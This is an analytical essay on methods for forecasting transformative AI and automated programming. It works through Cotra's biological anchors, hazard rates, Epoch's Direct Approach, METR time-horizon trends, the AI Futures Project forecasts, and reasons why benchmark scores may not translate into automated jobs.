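Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year, while Cotra had expected roughly 1.3-fold. She started from a study of image recognition that implied 1.7-fold, then lowered the figure because the test was narrow. The adjustment was sensible but made the forecast worse. Astral Codex Ten explains that image recognition was an easy task with few gains left, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic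 progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected early on that such a complicated model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. He was mostly worried about chip prices but also mentioned algorithms.

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her most important reason was that she now pictured a lower threshold. She had been imagining a model that could do nearly all remote work, especially scientific research, but now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because that could quickly lead to the rest. So a forecaster can arrive at a different date, even with no change in the trends, by deciding that a different ability is the one that matters.

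### When the event hasn't happened yet

As compute passes one level after another without the event, the probability that the forecaster gave to those levels moves to higher thresholds, and some of it lies just ahead. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that the event happens now, given that it hasn't happened so far:

h = g × f(x) / (1 − F(x))

Here x is the current level of compute in orders of magnitude and g its annual growth, as before. F(x) is the probability the forecaster originally gave to thresholds below x, and f(x) is the density at x, or the probability per order of magnitude. Take the earlier example, a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2, with compute growing by one order of magnitude a year:

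| Level reached without the event | Hazard rate | Chance within the next year | Expected further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 7% a year | 10% | 3.3 years |
| 28 | 14% a year | 18% | 2.6 years |
| 29 | 25% a year | 28% | 2.0 years |
| 30 | 40% a year | 38% | 1.6 years |

The second and third columns differ because the hazard rate keeps changing during the year and the event can happen only once.

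After two years without the event, the hazard rate has more than tripled, and the expected date has moved about nine months later. The expected wait is still about 15 months shorter than it was at the start. A forecaster who applies the same distribution correctly will keep moving the date later in this way, although people sometimes mock forecasters for doing so.

The hazard rate is proportional to the growth rate of effective compute. If compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, the hazard rate would be 3.5% at 27 and 13% at 29, and compute would take four years to grow from 27 to 29. If effective compute stopped growing, the hazard rate would be zero, since every threshold would be either ruled out or out of reach.

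Cotra made an update of this kind in 2020. She gave almost no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run. Between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, she reduced the probability less as the requirement rose, cutting it by about half at 10²⁵. This removed around 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but hardly affected the others. She reduced the probability even for levels nobody had reached, because AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million to train and companies would have paid much more if they had good reason to expect a transformative model.

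The same update would be larger today. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, Grok 4's training run in 2025 would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the median for the lifetime anchor, so most of that anchor's 5% probability should now move to the other anchors. If compute also passed the whole range of the short-horizon anchor without the event, the probability reserved for requirements above all the anchors would rise from 10% to about 13%, because a long run of compute levels without the event is also evidence that the anchors are too low.

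A large training run tests only the methods its developers used. If a run of 10²⁹ effective FLOP spent on predicting text doesn't produce a transformative model, the same amount of compute might still be enough with a different kind of training.

### A requirement derived from the loss

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, uses the scaling law for loss instead of comparisons with biology. Imagine a judge who reads a text and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The further the model's loss is above its floor, the less text the judge needs. If the gap is ε per token, an ideal judge who starts with even odds will typically reach odds of ten to one after

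k = ln(10) / ε ≈ 2.3 / ε

tokens. With a gap of 0.1, 23 tokens are enough. With a gap of 0.001, the judge needs about 2,300, or several pages.

If even an ideal judge couldn't tell a model's research papers from those of human scientists, the model could presumably do the scientists' written work. The forecaster therefore chooses the length of text that matters, calculates how small the gap must be, and uses the scaling law to find the compute needed to reach it. Text ten times as long requires a gap a tenth the size, which takes 6.7 orders of magnitude more compute if the gap shrinks in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is training compute.

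This standard is very strict, because a model could do work good enough for an employer in a style that immediately identifies it as a model. Epoch allows for human judges who need more text than an ideal judge would, and treats the resulting estimate as a soft upper bound on the compute required.

The method's advantage over the biological anchors is that researchers can measure how loss responds to compute, but nobody can measure how many operations evolution performed. However, the method depends on the floor under the loss, which nobody knows. With a loss of 0.76, the gap is 0.26 if the floor is 0.50 and 0.11 if the floor is 0.65, so an ideal judge would need 9 tokens in the first case and 21 in the second. The method also depends on the length of text that matters, which is a matter of judgement, like Cotra's horizon length. Someone who thinks that research consists of page-long steps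 will get a far lower compute requirement than someone who thinks a model must keep up the imitation for an entire book.

### A separate threshold for each task

Both methods described so far treat transformative AI as a single event with one threshold. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's, and Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model give different tasks different thresholds, so AI automates the economy gradually. In both models, developers need enough compute to run the AI as well as to train it before they can automate a task.

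The same mathematics can describe many tasks with different thresholds, but the curve then gives the share of tasks that AI can do. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2. AI can then do 7% of tasks when compute is at 27, 16% at 28, 31% at 29, 50% at 30 and 84% at 32. If there were instead a single unknown threshold, the 50% at 30 would be the probability that compute had passed it.

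When there are many thresholds, a forecaster can observe some of them being crossed early. If AI can do 7% of tasks at a log10 compute of 27, that is evidence about where the rest of the curve lies. But the forecaster also has to know how widely the thresholds are spread. Going from 7% to 90% of tasks takes 5.6 more orders of magnitude of compute if the standard deviation is 2, and 8.3 more if it is 3. Economists also have to agree on what counts as a task and on when AI can do it.

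Some of the tasks are in AI research, and automating those speeds up the trend. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model includes this feedback and moves the median date from 2053 to 2043. Someone later recalculated it with Epoch's growth figures and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a good result for Cotra's approach because it matches what many forecasters now expect. But agreement with other forecasts doesn't confirm the estimated compute requirement, which remains untested until the event happens.

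This feedback is now central to Cotra's forecasts. She has since joined METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of that year. She defined full automation as the point at which firing every human researcher and engineer would slow progress by only 25%. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years, but for the first time she saw no solid trend she could extend to show it wouldn't happen soon.

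In November 2026, METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to research. In the example above, doubling the growth rate would raise the hazard rate at 27 from 7% to 14% a year.

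Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. That is much earlier than her model's median of 2052, but she was describing a simple extrapolation, not her median. Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, and Cotra has called for far more and better evidence.

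### Whether the distribution contains any information

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the anchors have no bearing on how much compute AGI would require. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. AI may differ from the brain as much in its use of computation as in its use of electricity. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had also based forecast dates on the brain's computing power, and Yudkowsky saw Cotra's report as a more elaborate version of the same mistake. He also expected researchers to find new methods that a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent.

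Karnofsky answers that biological anchors are better for setting bounds on the date than for pinpointing it. If a crude search on the scale of evolution would eventually produce a transformative model, then the compute required can't exceed what that search would use, however differently AI works. This is a reasonable defence of the evolution anchor as a ceiling, but it gives little support to the lifetime anchor, since the efficiency of a child's learning doesn't show that developers can match it. Even the ceiling assumes that AI is limited by compute and not by a lack of training data for crucial tasks.

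Yudkowsky expected a new method to overturn the trends, but Astral Codex Ten argues that none has yet, and that reasoning models were too small a change to count. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He therefore expected earlier dates than Cotra did, and so far the evidence favours him on that.

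A second objection is that the weights are only Cotra's judgement. She agrees, and says they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The size of the reserve matters more. Raising it from 10% to 25%, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, would lower the probability by 2050 from 47% to 39%. Raising it to 50%, which Cotra does not see how anyone could defend, would lower the probability to 26%.

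Critics also say that a distribution over 20 orders of magnitude merely states the forecaster's ignorance. It doesn't reduce that ignorance, and its width alone can determine the forecast for the next few years. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of compute is 27 and rises by one a year, and two forecasters both centre the threshold on 34. If one uses a standard deviation of 2 and the other uses 5, the first gives a 0.1% chance that compute reaches the threshold within a year and the second gives 3.7%. The second estimate is over thirty times as high, though that forecaster has no extra reason to expect the ability soon.

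That is also the best reply to critics who reject the anchors because nobody knows the requirement. They should have a wide distribution, so they can't also be confident that the event is decades away. Astral Codex Ten accuses many of Cotra's critics of treating the model's uncertainty as a reason to carry on as normal, though the event could come earlier than the model implied as well as later. Cotra's own distribution was probably too narrow at the early end, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

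## Dating automated programming from the length of tasks AI completes

Cotra's revised forecast assumed that automating AI research would quickly lead to the rest, and much of AI research is programming. The time horizon measures programming ability more directly than training compute does. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The threshold is then a horizon such as a month or a year of a programmer's work, and the trend is the rate at which horizons double.

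### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and reasoning tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. The 170 tasks ranged from small software chores to machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours. For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the time t that an expert needs:

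p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

This is the same logistic function as in the Epoch index, with the logarithm of the task's length as the measure of difficulty. The slope β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon.

The time an expert needs for a task is a good predictor of whether a model will succeed at it. METR's blog post of the same title (2025) suggests this is because AI agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single one. The arithmetic of the 50-step task leads to the same expectation.

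Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. The curve also gives the horizon at other success rates, since a model succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × e^(−logit(p)/β). Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and, for illustration, a slope of 1:

| Success rate | Longest task at that rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

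If time horizons double every four months, models reach 80% success on 16-hour tasks eight months after they reach 50%. They reach 99% more than two years after they reach 50%.

METR's last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. In the original data the points lay close to a straight line, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January with more tasks, and found a doubling time of 89 days since the start of 2024. Later estimates are nearer four months. These are METR's values for some of the models:

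| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values are from January. In March, METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to a little over a month of growth.

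### Measuring beyond the longest tasks

The last value in the table is only a lower bound. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to a METR progress report (2026). METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page for tracking new models, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

If the curve has a slope of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 67% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon succeeds on 80%. On ten such tasks, the expected difference is between one and two successes, which is about as much as the count typically varies by chance. A forecaster who can't tell these two models apart is unsure of the starting point by one doubling, or four months.

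Errors in the human times also affect the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous LessWrong author, reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026). METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as its exact length, ignoring those who failed, and estimates the length when nobody finished. Counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, equal to about two months of growth at most. If all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equal to nearly five months of growth.

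The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data from METR.

In November 2026 METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. They add more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement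 than on coding.

### From a horizon to a date

If the best model has a horizon of h, an event requires a horizon of H, and horizons double every τ months, the wait is

T = τ × log₂(H / h)

This is the formula for a crossing date again, with doublings as the unit of distance. Starting from 16 hours, it gives these waits in months:

| Required horizon | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
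|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 21 | 28 | 49 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 26 | 34 | 60 |

The middle column puts the three crossings in May 2027, July 2028 and January 2029, counting from METR's test of Mythos Preview in March 2026.

Because the horizon grows so fast, even a very vague threshold gives a fairly narrow range of dates. Someone who can't say whether automated programming requires a horizon of one working week or ten working years is unsure by a factor of 500, which is nine doublings, or three years. By comparison, Cotra's compute requirement ranged over more than 20 orders of magnitude.

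The narrow range depends on a steady doubling time. When Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's expected compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a one-month horizon at 80% success arrived seven years later than the simple trend implies, partly because developers also need compute to find better algorithms. Growth could also speed up, for instance if AI helps build its successors. The next table compares steady four-month doublings with two invented alternatives, one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and one in which growth runs at half speed after the first year.

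| Required horizon | Steady growth | Each doubling 10% quicker | Half speed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 14 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| One working year | 28 months | 21 months | 44 months |
| Three working years | 34 months | 24 months | 56 months |

The shape of the trend barely changes the date for the one-month threshold, but it moves the date for the threshold of three working years by more than two and a half years. That is far more than the six months between the one-year and three-year thresholds under steady growth.

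### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made the best-known forecasts based on METR's scale. Its model predicts when an *automated coder* will arrive. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

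The definition compares how much software output a company would lose without its engineers and how much it would lose without the AI, so a company can have an automated coder while its engineers are still valuable. For example, a company meets the definition if its output would fall by 60% without the engineers and by 80% without the AI. The point at which a company needs no programmers comes later.

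The original version of the model used METR's horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder requires (AI Futures Project, 2026). The forecaster decides how long a horizon the job needs, works out how much effective compute would produce it, and estimates when developers will have that much. The model also accounts for AI speeding up research in the meantime.

The model represents uncertain inputs as probability distributions. Suppose a forecaster centres the distribution for the required horizon on one working year, with a standard deviation of three doublings. About two thirds of the probability then lies between six working weeks and eight working years. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, this uncertainty contributes a standard deviation of 12 months to the date.

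The group's forecasts have moved several times, and the event it forecasts has changed as well. These are the dates that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, has given:

| Forecast made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

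The December forecast, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated. This part of the change came from a revised assumption about feedback, not from a new measurement of the trend or a new threshold.

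In April Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by about a year and a half. Eli Lifland, another member of the group, changed his forecast by a similar amount. METR's newer data pointed to faster growth, and Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That cut is worth 1.6 doublings, or about six months if horizons double every four. By this simple reckoning a little over a third of his revision came from changing his mind about the threshold, and would have happened even if METR had published nothing new. (The share in the full model may differ, because its inputs interact.)

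Part of the revision came from Kokotajlo lowering the threshold, so a reader who sees only the two medians could mistake the whole revision for evidence that AI is progressing faster than expected. He may have had good reasons to lower it, since working with better coding agents can change a person's view of what full automation would require. But that view is a judgement about the job that METR's measurements can't confirm.

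The November forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) are for a harder event, the arrival of a *superhuman AI researcher*. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters all expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The group now expects this harder event before the date Kokotajlo gave in April for an automated coder, so its outlook has changed by more than the medians suggest.

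Task lengths played little part in this revision. The main cause was METR's study inside Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. They extended several trends from there. The trend in *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, and staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they cover the same short period and much of the data comes from one company.

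They also kept only the model's simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those histories the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to such a speed-up by then. These histories are therefore unusual, and what happens next in them may be a poor guide if the model was wrong in some other way. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, made the median date later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say the modelling may contain errors.

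Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. On thezvi, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He adds that small changes in how quickly an exponential accelerates can change the date dramatically.

### Exponential or S-shaped growth

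All these dates assume that horizons keep growing at least exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve over time to the horizons of the 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025. (METR's own S-shaped curve relates success to task length, not to time.) Growth on the fitted curve starts to slow at its *inflection point*, on 6 June 2025.

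Ge and colleagues' curve fitted METR's horizons with a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But the comparison favours their curve, because they chose it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds 4 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a 200-minute horizon by a tenth adds 400. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons had been rising in roughly a straight line. Ge and colleagues say that the two errors aren't directly comparable.

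Logarithms of task length are better for dating a threshold, because the time until AI reaches it depends on the number of doublings left. But a line fitted to seven years of logarithms gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5, so it would be slow to reflect a plateau that began last year.

METR's later measurements are strong evidence against the simple S-shaped curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 was released two months after that point and had a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's newer scale, so the ceiling could hardly be above seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month Ge and colleagues published their paper, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16. Estimates at that length have wide margins of error, but it would be strange for two successive models to score so far above a true ceiling.

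Ge and colleagues also proposed a more flexible model, in which an AI model's horizon is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They put the first inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. They also proved that if k technologies grow at the same rate and level off one after another at even intervals, their product grows exponentially at first, then loses 1/k of its original growth rate each time a technology levels off, and stops growing after the last.

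METR's trend has sped up, with the doubling time falling from seven months to about four. Under Ge and colleagues' model, this means a new technology must have started contributing to growth, and they think it was reasoning. A forecaster who predicts a plateau must therefore also predict that no other technology will start contributing. Ge and colleagues accept this, and say that growth will end if breakthroughs stop. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present their own curves as a sign of how fragile such forecasts are.

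The two-part model is harder to test because METR no longer had precise horizon estimates by the time of the model's second inflection. Other measures don't show the slowdown so far. Epoch's index was somewhat above its trend line in November 2026, and the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is hard to reconcile with the claim that base models had levelled off.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, gives a more specific reason to expect slower growth. It attributes the recent pace, about tenfold a year, to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Developers could increase the compute for this quickly while it was a small part of their spending. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as their total spending, and the post expected growth to reach this limit in 2026 or 2027. Unlike a fitted curve, this argument gives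 a cause and a date for the slowdown, and outsiders could check it if developers published how they divide their compute.

In reply to arguments from S-shaped curves, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says that knowing a trend must end someday doesn't tell anyone when it will. With no other information, a crude rule is that a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T / (T + t) of lasting another t years. METR's trend was seven years old in March 2026, which gives it a 71% chance of lasting the 34 months it would need to reach a three-year horizon. The faster trend, which doubles every four months, was only about two years old, so the same rule gives it a 41% chance of lasting that long.

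### Whether long tasks add up to a programmer's job

No measurement shows that an AI with a time horizon of one year, or of three, could replace programmers. Forecasters assume that some horizon is long enough and choose its length. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace, and that its tasks cover only programming and AI research. This narrow coverage matters less for forecasting automated programming than for other jobs, but the tasks still have to resemble programmers' daily work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and objects to inferring from them that AI can replace workers. It also reports that the AI Futures Project called the benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", though the best available benchmark may still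 be a weak one.

There are arguments for both shorter and longer thresholds. Programmers rarely work for a year on one thing without breaking it into parts, checking them and asking colleagues. If AI can divide up projects in the same way, a horizon of a few weeks might be enough. On the other hand, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and real projects often have neither. A forecaster may choose a longer horizon to make up for this, but then the one working year represents the benchmark ability needed for shorter, messier work rather than for a year-long project, and nobody knows how to convert between the two.

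METR also could not easily test a model at such a threshold. Timing three experts on each of ten year-long tasks would take 30 years of expert work, and the models would have changed completely by the time it was done.

While horizons double every four months, even a tenfold error in the chosen task length moves the date by only 13 months. The date would be off by much more if programming depends on something that longer tasks don't measure. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the move to more creative tests and wasn't surprised by these results. An engineer who decides what to build needs this sort of judgement. If a model lacks it, a company would still keep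 its engineers, even if the model could pass every checkable task that takes a month or a year.

AI may also improve at a different rate on real work than on benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded in October on 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between real work and METR's chart is widening. Suppose the horizon on a company's own work is three hours and an automated coder needs a horizon of one working month. The horizon must then double 5.8 times, which takes 23 months if real work improves as fast as the benchmark and 46 months if it improves half as fast.

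## From test scores to automated jobs

By 2018, language models scored higher than people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Several other conditions must be met before a good test score leads to an automated job. Some raise the capability threshold, some make it harder to locate, and some delay the effects after a model has crossed it.

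### How often the work must succeed

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a time horizon at 50% success "does not address reliable performance", and adds that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first measured the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The difference is 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months if horizons double every four months.

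How reliable the AI must be depends on whether someone can check its work cheaply. Suppose a person would do a task for w, an AI attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and the person redoes the task whenever the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p, using it saves money when a + c + (1 − p)w is less than w, or

p > (a + c) / w

If a $400 task costs $40 for the AI to attempt and $60 to check, using the AI saves money at any success rate above 25%. But if nobody can check the result and a failure costs $10,000, the AI must succeed more than 96% of the time. On an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, and with horizons doubling every four months, models get from 25% to 96% on the same task in about two years. So the need for reliability moves the threshold by a different amount for each employer, which someone who knows the costs can estimate.

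The same formula covers wages. If the AI and the checking cost more than the person, no success rate is high enough to make automation save money. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at the list prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, several times what most programmers earn. It also buys a lot of running time. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher per calendar day. These figures don't give the cost of replacing anyone, because an hour of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's work.

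Cost also affects when AI reaches the threshold for automating a job, and delays it more where wages are low. If the price of having AI do a given piece of work halves every year, AI that has just become cheaper than a programmer in one country will take another two years to become cheaper than one who earns a quarter as much elsewhere.

### Work that is hard to specify

Real work is messier than benchmark tasks. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, their goals can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the work well.

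This makes it harder to tell whether the threshold has been crossed, because there is no longer a single success rate to compare with it. When OpenAI first published success rates for its researchers' own tasks, in September, it left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that out of 100 tasks an agent clearly completes 35, clearly fails 40, and leaves 25 in doubt. Its success rate is 47% if the doubtful cases are left out, but the true rate could be from 35% to 60%. On the curve used above, rising from 35% to 60% takes about six months.

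It is also unclear how much human help a task can involve and still count as a success. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's agents sometimes produce work that looks finished but needs heavy correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. An employer who pays to have the work checked but finds the mistakes only later gets no benefit from the checking.

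### Benchmark horizons and real company work

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares benchmark horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He estimates the benchmark horizons from models' scores on the Epoch index, using a rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the horizon. These estimates are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

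Closing a gap of that size would take just over five doublings, or about 20 months at the benchmark's pace. But the two sides of the comparison measure human time differently. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold, which would take only seven or eight months to close.

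The evidence that the gap is growing comes only from OpenAI, since Google has published figures for just one period. The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's own estimates. The other two come from S-shaped curves drawn through the middle of each range of task lengths, so they are rough:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
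| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October curve agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, even without his adjustment. It also supports his claim that highly reliable work is improving slowly, since the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double at this rate. But the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, nearly as fast as on the benchmark. Whether real work is falling behind the benchmark therefore depends on the success rate an employer needs. (The 80% figures are the less certain ones, because they extend the curves well beyond the two published success rates.)

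Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures overstate progress if researchers have learned what agents are good at, and understate it if they now trust agents with harder work. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which is some reason to suspect that the figures understate progress.

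### The parts of a job that remain

An average success rate also hides large differences between tasks. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal part of what its agents wrote. The company's researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra's pretraining. Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with the company's coding agent.

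*GPTs are GPTs* (2023) followed earlier studies in treating each job as a bundle of tasks, and concluded that AI tools could rarely do nearly all the tasks in a job. Models have improved greatly since then, but fully automating a job still requires AI to do every essential task. Suppose a job has ten essential tasks, and the date on which AI masters each is uncertain, with a mean of five years from now and a standard deviation of two years. If the dates are independent, the expected date for the last task is about eight years away. A forecast of full automation based on the average task would be about three years too early on average.

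*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with autonomous agents. Yet MIT Sloan reports that developers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) puts the rise in releases at 20%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise.

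Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, the steps that still depend on people. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula for output with that elasticity, giving coding (A) and human work (H) equal weight, is

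Y = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

Suppose A and H both start at 1. Raising A to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by 24%. Raising A without limit raises output by 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but they give a result close to the measured one. With these weights, even infinitely fast coding would barely increase output further until AI also took over some of the human work.

AI therefore crosses the threshold for automating a job only when it can do the hardest essential task, and output may not show how close AI is to doing so. Output could stay almost flat while AI masters nine tasks out of ten, then rise quickly when it masters the tenth.

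### Whether there is a crossing to date

Even after AI can do a whole job, employers need time to adopt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and computing. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, they write that companies must first build useful products, retrain staff and reorganise their work, and that governments must settle the laws. On this view, AI's abilities could improve exactly as forecast and still take decades to affect employment.

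They go further and deny that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a threshold worth dating. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose first test had clearly succeeded and had immediate effects. They argue that neither would be true of AGI. Some commentators said that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 was already AGI, and nothing in particular followed.

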